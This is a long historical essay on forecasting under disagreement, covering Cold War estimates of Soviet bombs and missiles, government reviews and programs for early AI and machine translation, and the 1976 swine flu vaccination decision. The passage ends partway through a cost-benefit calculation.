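Szilard, Bethe and Seitz predicted the first Soviet bomb about two years too late, and the CIA's most probable date was about four years too late. The agency's analysts began with a range of 1950 to 1953, but as they studied the question further, they moved steadily toward 1953, the less accurate end.

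They started from uranium because they thought they could measure it. Soviet ore often contained only 1% or 2% uranium, and Groves had quietly gained control of 97% of the world's known supply. Most outside commentators did not know this, which helps explain why people with more secret information tended to give later dates. Gordin writes that the shortage did slow the Soviet project. But uranium is fairly common, and the CIA was relying on surveys by geologists who had seldom looked for it, because its main use before the war was as a yellow pigment.

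The analysts had good evidence early on that the surveys were wrong. In December 1946 an engineer at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was making very pure calcium for shipment to the Soviet Union. By January it was sending 30 tons a month, while the United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. Pure calcium can be used to separate uranium metal from ore, and nothing else could explain such quantities. The shipments were enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts decided that Soviet uranium reserves, as they had estimated them, could not support such a program, and concluded that it was going badly.

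They did raise their estimate of the reserves in 1948. That July, Truman received the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), which raised the forecast of how many bombs the Soviet Union might have by 1955 but kept mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first one.

Groves had given more weight to industry. He thought Soviet physicists could work out the science in a few years, but that a ruined economy could not build the factories. Gordin thinks Groves was right about the obstacles but underestimated Stalin's ability to force an impoverished country to put the bomb first and to seize industrial equipment from Central and Eastern Europe.

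Almost none of the forecasters accounted for espionage. As late as July 1950, months after the British had arrested the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs, the CIA believed that the Soviet Union had gained nothing from spying on the Manhattan Project. Without the year or two that the spies probably saved, the first Soviet test might have come in 1950 or 1951, close to the dates that the physicists and the British gave but still earlier than the CIA's.

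Many forecasters also did not specify which event they were predicting. "Five years" could mean five years to a working reactor, a first test or a stockpile. Gordin finds that people who said five years in 1945 were still saying it in 1947 and 1949. He sees a similar problem in forecasts of AGI.

### What relied on the late date

In a covering note to the July 1949 estimate, the State Department told senior officials that military planners also used these forecasts. To be on the safe side, the planners assumed that the Soviet Union would solve its remaining problems reasonably quickly. Even so, the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb was four years away.

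The United States almost had no way to detect the test. According to Northrup and Rock's internal history of the detection system, the Air Force asked for $30 million to develop it in the 1949 budget year. A review committee chaired by Robert Oppenheimer doubted some of the methods, and the request shrank to $12 million and then $6 million. Oppenheimer had written in April 1948 that the Soviet Union would not have a bomb "for a long time to come". His committee's objections were mostly technical, but the belief that a Soviet bomb was far off must have made the spending easier to postpone.

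On September 3, 1949, a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust from the first Soviet atomic test on a paper filter. The detection system had raised 111 earlier alerts, all with natural causes. At the analysis center in Washington, a chart from the previous day's briefing still gave 1953 as the most likely year for a Soviet bomb. Later that month, while scientists were confirming the test, defense research officials ordered a halt to further spending on detection, and the Air Force had to persuade them to reverse the order. According to Burr (2009), who edited a collection of documents on the Soviet test, the CIA's estimators issued another paper on September 20 that gave mid-1953 as their estimate for the first Soviet bomb. Truman announced the Soviet test three days later.

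The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Congress that the agency had been wrong by only a few months. He was counting from mid-1950, the earliest date in the forecast, which he had described to Truman as only "remotely possible". One senator read out the most probable date, and another called it a "very bad mis-estimate". A forecast that gives both dates is useful only if its author does not choose afterwards which one it should be judged by.

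The US government had underestimated the Soviet program, but it reacted quickly to the first Soviet test. Within eight months it had approved the hydrogen bomb program and received *NSC 68*, an interagency report that called for massive military spending.

### Five hundred bombers become five hundred missiles

One intelligence chief had protested that the CIA's optimistic December 1947 estimate would lull its readers into a false sense of security and give them no incentive to act. He offered no better evidence about the Soviet program. By his reasoning, an alarming estimate is better than a reassuring one, whatever the evidence. Alarming estimates were plentiful in the 1950s.

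In 1955 American observers at a Moscow air show counted 28 Bison bombers, which seemed able to reach the United States. Air Force intelligence assumed that the Soviet Union had about twice as many, and the official estimate soon predicted 500 within four or five years. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, by Bird and Bird, reprints the journalist Fred Kaplan's account of how this "bomber gap" vanished. CIA economists studied the tail numbers of Bisons in photographs. They saw numbers ending in 10 to 14 and in 20 to 24, but none ending in 15 to 19. The factory was therefore building bombers in batches of five rather than the ten the Air Force had assumed.

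The estimators dropped the large bomber forecast only after the Soviet Union announced its first successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched the Sputnik satellite that October. In November they forecast 500 Soviet ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier under a crash program. According to Kaplan, the Air Force had replaced "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the number, which came from a calculation of how many weapons the Soviet Union would need to destroy its American targets. A special estimate in December moved the possible date for 500 missiles up to between mid-1960 and mid-1961.

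That November President Eisenhower also received the Security Resources Panel's *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1957), known as the Gaither report after the panel's chairman. The panel warned that by 1959 the Strategic Air Command, which operated the American nuclear bombers, might be "almost completely vulnerable" to a Soviet missile attack. It recommended spending an extra $19 billion on weapons and $25 billion on civil defense over five years.

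### Three estimates from one body of evidence

The Soviet Union then tested far fewer missiles than expected. By August 1958 the CIA had counted six ICBM tests. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at the company that made America's Atlas ICBM, told the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, that the true number must be much higher. In his company's experience, a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was ready for use, so six tests did not fit a forecast of hundreds of missiles. His reasoning was sound, but a search found no missing tests, so it counted against the forecast. A year later a panel of missile experts, which had expected 30 to 40 tests by then, found only 25 and concluded that the Soviet program was moving at a "deliberate" pace.

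The agencies read this evidence differently. These are their forecasts of the Soviet ICBM force in mid-1963, when the actual number of launchers was 91.

| Estimate issued | CIA or agreed view | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 350–450 | 640 | Low end of the agreed range |
| August 1960 | 400 | 700 | 200 |
| June 1961 | 150–300 | 550 | 100–200 |

Each service's estimate suited its budget. A large Soviet force justified a large American one, which the Air Force would mostly operate, while a small Soviet force left more money for the Army and Navy. Rivalry between the services explains why the estimates differed, but not why even the low ones were too high. The CIA bought no missiles, yet its estimate was more than four times too high. In August 1960 even the Army and Navy expected the Soviets to have about 50 ICBMs by mid-1961, when they actually had four launchers.

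All of them had assumed that the Soviet Union would widely deploy the missile it was testing, the SS-6. It worked well as a space rocket but was a poor weapon, because it needed huge support facilities and a fuel that could not stay in the missile for long. The CIA later concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for better models.

Sherman Kent chaired the board that drafted the estimates. In a February 1961 note, which is among the papers filed as the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970), he wrote that the evidence on production and deployment was "fragmentary and equivocal" and that his board would have preferred to give no figures. It gave them because the missile was too important to leave out. Readers who saw the range "140 to 200" could not tell that the board would rather have said it did not know.

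Analysts discounted good evidence of a large uranium program in 1947, and in 1960 they discounted the lack of evidence for a large missile force, arguing that spy planes had not photographed all the places where missiles might be. That argument was partly sound, but one CIA analyst calculated that a program of the size forecast would need up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories, and nobody had found signs of them.

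### Who saw the dissents

When the July 1948 forecast reached Truman, every agency that had reviewed it agreed with it. It did not include the earlier date that prominent physicists had published, or the calcium shipments that pointed to a much larger program.

Eisenhower was better informed. The August 1960 estimate contained 36 dissenting footnotes and a chart of the competing forecasts. He also knew how the bomber gap had ended, because he had asked an aide to review the old estimates. He therefore had reason to doubt the missile gap, and he resisted much of the pressure to respond to it.

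Most people outside the administration saw only one side. Senator Stuart Symington, a former Air Force secretary and the leading critic of Eisenhower's missile policy, got his figures from Air Force sources. Eisenhower told him that those sources did not know everything, but could not mention the secret flights of the U-2 spy plane. Analysts at RAND, then working largely for the Air Force, also received only its estimates. They tested their conclusions by assuming an attack with 150 or 250 missiles instead of 500. They thought this was a generous reduction, not knowing that some agencies expected only 50.

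The people who drafted the official estimates received the Army and Navy forecast, but few took it seriously. The two services had an obvious budget motive, and the head of naval intelligence had refused for years to believe that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. Gordin notes that in the 1940s the Air Force had favored early dates for the Soviet bomb and the Navy late ones. Each service kept the same bias for more than a decade. The Air Force's bias was in the right direction for the bomb and the Navy was closer on missiles, but neither record shows much skill.

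Senators were suspicious for a different reason, which was that the administration had changed the basis for its estimates. In January 1960 Defense Secretary Thomas Gates explained that earlier figures were based on what the Soviet Union could do, while the new ones were based on what it probably would do. Greg Thielmann, in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, argues that much of the gap had come from comparing the missiles the Soviet Union might be able to build with those the United States actually planned. Gates's change was an improvement, but it lowered the numbers in an election year, and Senator Lyndon Johnson opened a hearing by demanding to know the reason for it.

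### Photographs settle the matter

The dispute was hard to end because the skeptics needed photographs of every possible missile site to show that the Soviet Union had few missiles. U-2 planes had covered too little of the country for that, and Eisenhower had stopped the flights for 16 months, partly in the hope of an arms agreement. On May 1, 1960, the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 that was on its way to photograph suspected missile sites, and there were no more flights over the country after that.

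In August 1960, after a long series of failures, a CORONA satellite returned film that covered more of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. The next successful mission, in December, photographed an ICBM site. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for Britain and the United States, said the missile gap was a hoax and Khrushchev had been bluffing. His word alone would not have settled the question, but clearer photographs that summer showed that many suspected sites had no missiles or were barely under construction.

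On September 21, 1961, the agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 launchers able to fire at the United States, and that the number would not rise much in the following months. Three months earlier the agreed figure had been 50 to 100. A few months of photographs had removed most of the disagreement, which the agencies had recorded in footnotes through years of argument over the same evidence.

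The Air Force still dissented, predicting that the Soviet Union would deploy the SS-6 as a stopgap and then build later missiles much faster than the other agencies expected. Officers at the Strategic Air Command had earlier claimed that the Soviets were hiding ICBMs in barns and medieval monasteries. Photographs could not easily refute this claim because they showed only the roofs. Day's *Of myths and missiles* dates the definitive proof to a satellite mission late in 1961, which ruled out large numbers of missiles in unexplored parts of Siberia.

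### What the high estimates bought

After Sputnik, the United States started or sped up about a dozen programs for attacking the Soviet Union, according to Bird and Bird. The Air Force spread its bombers over more bases and began keeping some of them in the air. Congress funded science education and student loans. The shock of Sputnik probably mattered at least as much as the missile forecasts, and most of the members of Congress who voted for the money had never read one.

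The United States would have bought many of the missiles anyway. In November 1957, before the Gaither report could have had an effect, the United States already planned to have 24 Atlas missiles ready by 1960 and 65 by 1961. Work on Polaris, the submarine-launched missile, had also begun before Sputnik. The first Atlas was ready for use in September 1959. Thielmann writes that the United States never had fewer deployed ICBMs than the Soviet Union during the supposed gap.

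The buildup also continued after the gap had disappeared. The United States deployed 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs, all after the September 1961 estimate. Officials had already withdrawn the forecast of a gap, so it cannot have been the main reason for completing that force, although it may have helped win support for the program earlier.

Eisenhower did not accept everything the Gaither panel wanted. His budget officials calculated that the government could afford the panel's most urgent measures and still run a surplus over five years, but that adding fallout shelters for the public would create a $19 billion deficit. The country never built the national shelter system.

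### Was it prudent to plan on the highest estimate?

Supporters of the Air Force's approach could argue that building too few missiles would be a much worse mistake than building too many. Unnecessary missiles would waste money, but too few could leave the United States unable to retaliate, which might invite an attack. The argument was stronger in 1957 than it looks now, because the Soviet Union had just tested an ICBM before the United States had a working one, and eight years earlier it had built an atomic bomb long before American officials expected.

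This was a good argument for protecting the bombers. In August 1960 the Air Force thought that Soviet missiles could damage most bomber bases by mid-1961, and the CIA expected the same danger later that year. Anyone who accepted either estimate had reason to disperse the bombers and keep some ready to take off within minutes. Only the Army and Navy forecast supported a different policy, because it implied that the bases would be safe until about 1963, when submarines and protected missile silos would be available. Nobody could yet show that this forecast was right, so better protection for the bombers was a reasonable precaution.

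The argument is much weaker as a reason to buy more missiles. The United States needed enough weapons to survive an attack and strike back. A few that the Soviet Union could not destroy, such as those on submarines, were more useful than many on exposed bases. Yet the Air Force resisted putting its bombers in hardened underground shelters, citing the cost, perhaps $10 billion or more, and doubts that the shelters would work. Kaplan thinks the real reason was that shelters would have weakened the case for dispersal and airborne patrols, which helped to justify more bombers. If so, the Air Force was using the highest estimate of the threat to support the response it preferred.

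Planning on the highest estimate also rewards whoever produces it. The Air Force could treat every additional Soviet missile as another target to hit and another threat to its own missiles, and both were reasons it needed more missiles. Khrushchev benefited as well, because he wanted Americans to overestimate his strength. Nothing limited how high the estimates could go. In June 1961, when the Soviet Union had four ICBM launchers, the Air Force forecast that it would have 1,450 by mid-1966.

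For the Soviet atomic bomb, planning on the most alarming official forecast would have worked much better. Its date of mid-1950 was less than a year late, and preparing for it meant building a detection system that cost millions of dollars, not billions. The Air Force had such a system running by the spring of 1949 because a few officials, including Lewis Strauss, had pressed for one without waiting for the forecasters to agree.

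## Funding and cutting early AI research, 1966 to 1993

The people who knew most about early AI research were also asking governments to fund it. The US government had faced a similar problem when the Air Force forecast a Soviet missile force that would justify buying more American missiles. Reviewers in the United States in 1966 and Britain in 1973 sided with the skeptics, and funding shrank. From 1982, Japan, Britain, the European Community and the United States sided with the optimists and, together with industry, committed roughly $3 billion to advanced computing, including AI.

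### The American verdict on machine translation

By 1964 the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation had supported research on machine translation for about a decade, mainly to read Russian documents. At their request, the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. According to Hutchins's *ALPAC* (1996), two of its members had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned. The others included linguists, a psychologist and an AI researcher. The committee heard from active machine translation researchers, but none were members.

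ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) forecast "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". The committee had good evidence about the systems then in use. The Air Force ran one that translated about 100,000 Russian words a day, with people editing the output. It cost $36 per 1,000 words, slightly more than outside translators charged, and an average document took 109 days. In a test with physics texts, readers of the unedited output scored 29% lower on comprehension than readers of a human translation.

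The committee also explained why earlier results had misled people. In 1954 Georgetown University and IBM had demonstrated a translation program on simple sentences chosen for the purpose. Its output was more readable than anything systems produced ten years later from ordinary scientific articles.

Victor Yngve, who led the translation project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), agreed that the output was useless without editing. He was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible and economical, but thought it "anybody's guess" when researchers would have the knowledge it required. ALPAC did not dispute this and thought it wise to "press forward undaunted, in the name of science".

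The two sides' forecasts therefore differed little. ALPAC argued against spending more on practical systems mostly because the government would gain little from them. Federal agencies spent only about $13 million a year on translation of all kinds, and the main translation service used about 300 of its 4,000 contract translators in an average month. The committee wrote that its attitude might have been different if the need had been pressing.

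ALPAC did not recommend abandoning research on computers and language. Some people feared that officials would read the report as a reason to stop all of it, so the academy asked Pierce how much support the field needed. He suggested $2.5 million to $3 million a year. By the committee's count, the government had spent about $20 million over the previous decade on machine translation and related work, or about $2 million a year. Pierce was therefore asking for more money than before, but for different research. Hutchins thinks American translation research had received only $12 million to $13 million, because much of the military money had probably paid for computer equipment.

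Most readers remembered only the verdict on translation. Substantial American funding stopped for about twenty years, and researchers became almost ashamed to admit an interest in the subject. Nelson (1967) found that only a few American institutions still had projects. Part of this decline came before ALPAC, as projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan had ended in 1962 and Georgetown's funding had stopped after 1963. The University of Texas continued its project until 1975.

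Rough translations also turned out to be more useful than ALPAC had thought. The early systems satisfied many readers who needed information quickly, even though the quality was disappointing (Hutchins 2014). In 1970 the Air Force began using Systran, which was developed by Peter Toma. An earlier program of his had probably produced one of the committee's samples of bad output. The European Commission bought Systran in 1976. ALPAC had considered only the American government's need to read Russian, so it missed the demand from businesses and from governments that work in several languages.

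ALPAC's forecast was right for the next few years and gave no date for the longer term. Its advice to drop short-term projects and fund basic research fit that forecast. But ALPAC underestimated the demand for cheap, imperfect translation, and readers of the report wrongly concluded that useful machine translation would never arrive.

### Lighthill's review of British AI

In Britain, the Science Research Council was receiving a growing number of applications for AI research. The main research groups, at Edinburgh and Sussex, also wanted expensive American computers. The council's chairman asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician who specialized in fluid flow, to review the field. According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), the council said it wanted an outsider's unbiased view, but the historian Jon Agar has found that it gave Lighthill fairly strong guidance about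 what it expected.

Lighthill spent two months on the review and finished it in July 1972. The council published it the next year with replies from four other scientists, in the collection *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill divided AI into three parts. He thought advanced automation and computer models of the brain had made respectable but disappointing progress. He was much harsher on the third part, which was supposed to connect the other two. He called it "building robots", though it also included programs that played chess or understood language.

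Lighthill's main technical argument concerned the *combinatorial explosion*, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program has to search. If each chess player has 30 legal moves per turn, there are 810,000 possible sequences of four moves and about 656 billion sequences of eight. Lighthill concluded that programs coped with this only when people had supplied them with detailed knowledge of a narrow problem, and he therefore attributed the intelligence to the programmer.

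Some respected scientists had written to Lighthill that AI might achieve all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s and exceed human intelligence by 2000. Lighthill thought general systems that could learn and handle a large body of knowledge were unrealistic before the end of the century. He expected specialized work to do well over the next 25 years, general-purpose robots to keep disappointing, and AI to stop being a single field. He refused to base any decision on what might happen after 2000.

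The four replies were split. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, argued that the work Lighthill dismissed was the basic research that the other two parts depended on for ideas and trained people. He wrote that nobody could yet know how far better methods would overcome the combinatorial explosion. Donald Michie, who had founded the Edinburgh group, compared robots to the wind tunnels used to test theories of flight. He complained that Lighthill had not consulted the leading American researchers or asked to see the robotics work when he visited Edinburgh. John McCarthy, in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, noted that Lighthill listed many authors but cited no specific papers.

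Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, broadly agreed with Lighthill. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who worked at Edinburgh, accepted Lighthill's criticism of AI as technology but thought that programs were the best available way to express theories of the mind. Even Sutherland conceded that most British work was about seven years behind the leading American laboratories and that spending £1 million immediately would not be worthwhile.

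Lighthill's general forecast held up well, since by 2000 nobody had a general learning system of the kind he described. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 by combining enormous speed with chess knowledge from people, much as he thought a chess program would have to. Some of his specific judgments proved wrong within the same 25 years. He wrote that computer recognition of handwriting seemed "completely out of reach" and that large sums spent on recognizing ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted". By the late 1990s, banks were using programs that had learned to read handwritten checks, and people could buy dictation software for a home computer.

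Lighthill's review damaged British AI more widely than his forecast justified. He supported two of his three categories of AI research and made no costed recommendations. But an introduction to the published collection describes a "massive loss of confidence" in the whole field, including at the research council, that lasted almost a decade. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) notes that writers have treated Lighthill's criticisms as a major cause of the slowdown in AI research.

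One likely loss was the robotics work at Edinburgh. By 1973 Michie's group had a robot, Freddy, that could find the parts of a toy car in a heap and put them together. Lighthill had named factory assembly as one of the most promising uses of automation, and mentioned that Japan was about to spend £40 million on it. But the review cannot have caused all of Britain's later weakness in the field, because by Sutherland's account the country was already far behind.

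### Right about the programs, wrong about the field

ALPAC and Lighthill were mostly right about the programs they examined, but they could learn little from those programs about methods that nobody had yet tried on a large scale. Programmers in the 1960s wrote rules for grammar and meaning by hand. From the late 1980s, researchers at IBM instead had computers learn translation from millions of sentences that people had already translated, many from the records of the Canadian parliament. This required computing power and digital text that did not exist in 1966. Today's language models learn from far more text and can converse and solve problems in many subjects, an ability Lighthill thought was as remote as ever.

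Yngve had foreseen part of this when he told ALPAC that if automatic translation was possible at all, rapid improvements in computers would eventually make it economical. Lighthill thought that, at least in theorem proving, the combinatorial explosion rapidly cancelled out any gain from faster machines. That was true of programs that searched blindly through possibilities, but much less so of programs that learned from examples which possibilities to ignore.

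This does not mean that the governments should have kept funding the old projects. More money for machine translation in 1966 would mostly have paid for more handwritten rules, and the method that replaced them came from speech recognition. A benefit thirty or forty years away is also a weak reason to fund a large program. But spending a few million dollars a year on basic research made sense whether useful translation was ten years away or forty.

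### Japan backs the optimists

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) began the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project. Its planners wanted computers that could reason, understand speech and translate between languages. One target was translation with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90% accuracy. The project relied on *logic programming*, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. Engineers built special computers that used many processors at once to draw these conclusions. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the cost at ¥54.15 billion, or $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers.

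The project produced working machines and software, but not computers that conversed and translated as the planners had hoped. Ordinary computers improved so quickly that few customers had reason to buy specialized ones. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, thought the public had mistaken a general vision for the project's final targets. He praised the project's technical results, including the large gains in speed from using many processors together. He wrote that the project would be a total failure if judged by its economic impact so far, but that the impact would probably be enormous in the long run. More than thirty years later, logic programming, on which the project was based, is still a specialist tool.

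Bibel's optimism was typical of the people who assessed the project. Shapiro (1992), in *Report*, describes an evaluation workshop at which a series of logic programming researchers praised the project and urged two MITI officials to extend it. He jokingly called the researchers the "Logic Programming Mafia". Michie also had a stake in the field when he defended AI in Britain, but the council there had heard from an outsider too. MITI extended the project by one year, closed it in March 1993, and let anyone use the software for free.

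MITI's planners were right that computers would one day converse and translate, but wrong to expect this by the early 1990s. The measure they chose also did not suit their forecast, because believing that computers will learn to use language is no reason to believe they will do it through logic programming. Unlike the scientists who forecast the hydrogen bomb in 1949, MITI relied on one design, and a different approach worked.

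### Three answers to Japan

Other governments reacted to Japan's plans before there were any results. *The Fifth Generation*, a widely read 1983 book by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, warned that Japan could take over the computer industry. As with the atomic bomb, fear of a rival made it easier to argue for a large program. The rival was again less formidable than it seemed, since the American response cost more than twice as much as the Japanese project.

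| Program | Budget | Stated goals | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation (Japan), 1982–1993 | ¥54.15 billion ($417 million) | Computers that reason and use human language | Working parallel machines and free software; almost no sales |
| Alvey (Britain), 1983–1988 | £350 million, about £200 million of it public | Joint research on chips, software, knowledge-based systems and ways for people to use computers | Closer links between companies and universities; no recovery of the British computer industry |
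| ESPRIT (European Community), first phase 1984–1988 | 1.5 billion European currency units, half of it public | Joint research across borders to help European companies compete | Lasting research partnerships; European companies stayed behind their American and Japanese rivals |
| Strategic Computing Initiative (United States), 1983–1993 | About $1 billion | A self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a planning system for naval battles | No vehicle or pilot's assistant in service; planning software for the Navy; advances in speech recognition and parallel computing |

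Alvey and ESPRIT covered much of computing, including AI. They did not depend on one forecast about machine intelligence, so they still had some value when AI advanced more slowly than some people hoped. The choice to fund joint research was a bigger problem than the forecast. Both programs mainly aimed to make companies more competitive, and joint research was a weak way to do that because companies also needed to turn results into products and sell them, which neither program paid for.

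The American program depended more on timing. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which ran it, wanted to give the military intelligent machines within about ten years. In 1985 its experimental vehicle followed a road for about a kilometer at roughly walking pace. In 2005 a Stanford University car drove itself 132 miles across the Nevada desert in a race that DARPA organized. DARPA was right that such vehicles were possible, but its date was at least a decade too early.

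### What the missed goals left behind

All four programs trained people, and their supporters have often cited this as the main lasting benefit. A 1992 *New York Times* article, summarized by Watkins, credited the Fifth Generation project with training hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers. If it trained 1,000, the project cost about $417,000 per engineer, which could have paid for several doctorates. The software, the machines and the experience of building them also had value, but the fair comparison is with what the same money would have achieved in ordinary grants.

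The early American translation projects may have done better by this standard. ALPAC thought the projects' most important result was their effect on linguistics, because computers had revealed many grammatical ambiguities in sentences that people found clear. Hutchins doubts that this effect was as large as the committee believed. Lighthill likewise acknowledged that AI research had produced programming languages useful well outside the field. Neither benefit had been the reason for the funding.

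Equipment usually lost its value faster than skills did. The specialized computers of the 1980s were soon obsolete, while engineers could use what they had learned about parallel machines or speech recognition in other jobs. Because skills held their value longer, funding cuts were also hard to reverse. A government can double a research budget in a year, but it takes several years to train a doctoral student and much longer to develop an experienced supervisor.

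Britain cut back its support for AI research twice in two decades. Sutherland warned in 1972 that without basic research there would be too few trained people for the practical work that Lighthill supported. Ten years later the research council approved a new effort in "intelligent knowledge-based systems", which became part of Alvey, and had to expand a field it had neglected since Lighthill's review. When Alvey ended in 1988, the government declined to pay for a successor on a similar scale. In the United States, Jacob Schwartz took over DARPA's computing office in 1987 and cut its AI spending sharply, four years after the Strategic Computing Initiative began.

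Sutherland had suggested a steadier policy, in which the council would send young researchers to the best American laboratories, give them a suitable computer when they came back, and support any outstanding individual for five to seven years. This would have cost much less than Alvey and did not depend on when AI would succeed. But the council would have had to recognize outstanding people in a field whose experts disagreed about what good work was. Lighthill thought Britain was too poor to let scientists band together to protect each other's funding.

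## Acting before experts agreed: swine flu, recombinant DNA and the ozone layer

Sutherland's plan for British AI was cheap enough that it would have done little harm if he had been wrong about the field. The harm from an error often depends more on how people set up a decision than on the forecast behind it. In a *staged* decision, people commit to one step at a time, and a *reversible* decision is one they can undo later without much loss.

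In 1976 the United States began vaccinating its whole population against a swine flu pandemic that never came. In 1974 biologists paused some experiments on recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms, and later resumed them under strict rules. In 1987 governments agreed to limit chemicals they suspected of destroying the ozone layer. Experts disagreed about the danger in all three cases. The first two dangers turned out to be much smaller than people had feared, but only the swine flu program became known as a fiasco.

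The swine flu forecast concerned a disease rather than a technology, but it belongs with the others because the decision process is unusually well documented. Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) reconstructed that process in *The Swine Flu Affair* from official files and interviews with most of the main participants. The health secretary who inherited the program had asked them to do so.

### How a range of 2% to 20% disappeared

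In January 1976 many recruits at Fort Dix, an Army camp in New Jersey, fell ill with flu, and one died. Most had the usual strain, but the government's Center for Disease Control (CDC) found that a few, including the dead man, had a virus normally seen in pigs. It was related to the 1918 flu virus, which had killed about 500,000 Americans, and hardly anyone under 50 had antibodies to it. Blood tests suggested that up to 500 recruits had caught it from one another. But only 13 had become sick, and investigators found no spread between people anywhere else in the world.

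The CDC's outside advisers met on March 10. Edwin Kilbourne, a leading flu researcher, thought a pandemic was very likely. He had just argued in *The New York Times* that pandemics came every 11 years, citing 1946, 1957 and 1968. Most of the others put the chance at between 2% and 20%, but they did not tell each other their numbers, which they regarded as personal judgments, not science.

The range never reached President Gerald Ford.

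| Date in 1976 | Who | Chance of a pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| March 10 | Most of the advisers, privately | 2% to 20% |
| March 13 | David Sencer, director of the CDC, in a memo proposing mass vaccination | A "strong possibility" |
| March 15 | A health official, to Health Secretary David Mathews | "Unknown" |
| March 15 | Mathews, to the budget director | There "will be a major flu epidemic", killing a million Americans |
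| March 22 | Theodore Cooper, assistant secretary for health, to Ford | Possible, with the probability unknown |
| March 24 | Ford, to the public | A "very real possibility" |

The advisers' numbers also covered only the chance that the virus would spread. For a disaster like 1918, it would also have to be unusually deadly, and few of them expected that. If someone put both chances at 20%, the chance of another 1918 was 4%. At 2% each, it was 1 in 2,500. In his note, Mathews treated any pandemic as a repeat of 1918.

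In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, Sencer and Millar (2006) say the CDC deliberately played down the 1918 pandemic, and they blame Mathews's staff for bringing it up. Yet the second fact in Sencer's own memo was that the virus was related to one that had killed 450,000 Americans.

Ford tried to find out whether the experts disagreed. On March 24 he gathered a group of scientists and asked for a show of hands on whether to act, and every hand went up. He asked for objections and heard none, then offered to wait in the Oval Office for anyone who wanted to voice doubts privately, but nobody came. Many of the guests thought that he had already decided and that the meeting was staged. Russell Alexander, the adviser who had been most cautious on March 10, was not on the guest list. The show of hands also could not reveal that one person thought a pandemic likely and another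 gave it one chance in fifty.

Leaving out the probability did more damage in July, when Ford asked whether anything had changed. There had been no new cases for months, and most specialists thought the odds of a pandemic were dropping every week. Cooper replied, correctly, that a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown. If he had told Ford 10% in March, he would have had to give a lower figure in July.

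### Making the vaccine and giving it

Officials did face one urgent deadline, about two weeks away, for ordering a swine flu vaccine. Manufacturers grew flu vaccine in fertilized eggs and had just finished that year's supply. They usually slaughtered the roosters at that point, and if they did so, they could not start again for several months.

The government had much longer to decide whether to inject anyone than whether to order the vaccine. Sencer's memo nevertheless combined ordering the vaccine, planning its use and vaccinating 213 million people into a single "go or no go" decision. Neustadt and Fineberg think this was the central mistake. They argue that the government could have ordered the vaccine in March and made mass vaccination depend on a trigger that everyone could understand, such as a second outbreak of a certain size.

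Alexander had asked at the March 10 meeting at what point, in the spread of the disease or in the preparations, the government should stop and store the vaccine instead, but nobody answered. Neustadt and Fineberg turned his question into general advice to ask experts, before the decision, what evidence would change their recommendation and what they would then recommend. They thought doctors would find this easier than giving probabilities, which many doctors considered unprofessional.

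Sencer's staff had medical reasons not to stockpile the vaccine and wait. A person needs about two weeks to become immune after a flu shot, and in that time the virus could spread across a city, or across the country by plane. Officials also feared blame. One of them warned Sencer how it would look if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator. At the White House, the budget official Paul O'Neill saw no reason to make a busy president decide twice.

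Congress quickly provided $135 million, but over the summer insurers refused to cover the manufacturers, who would not release the vaccine without protection from lawsuits. Congress was reluctant to pass a bill providing that protection until an unexplained illness killed people who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia. For four days swine flu seemed a possible cause. Laboratories ruled it out on August 5, but by then the bill had gained support, and Ford signed it a week later.

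Vaccination began on October 1. Ten days later three elderly people died soon after getting shots at the same clinic in Pittsburgh, and nine states suspended their programs. The deaths were coincidental. Officials had expected such coincidences but had not warned the public about them. In November doctors in Minnesota reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare and occasionally fatal paralysis, among vaccinated people. The government suspended the program on December 16, after about 45 million people had received the vaccine.

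Guillain-Barré syndrome also occurs without vaccination, so investigators had to compare rates in vaccinated and unvaccinated people. A National Academies review describes 1,098 patients who developed the syndrome that autumn and winter, 532 of them after vaccination. The vaccine was associated with 8.8 extra cases per million people vaccinated, or about 400 in all. The review committee concluded that the evidence favored a causal link in adults.

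### Was mass vaccination an overreaction?

A rough calculation shows why March and October called for separate decisions. Officials later put the risk of dying from vaccine-related Guillain-Barré syndrome at about 1 in 2 million, so vaccinating everyone would have killed roughly 100 people. Let *p* be the chance of a pandemic and *D* the number of lives that early vaccination would save, compared with waiting for a second outbreak. Counting only deaths, early vaccination is worthwhile if

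*p* × *D* > 100.

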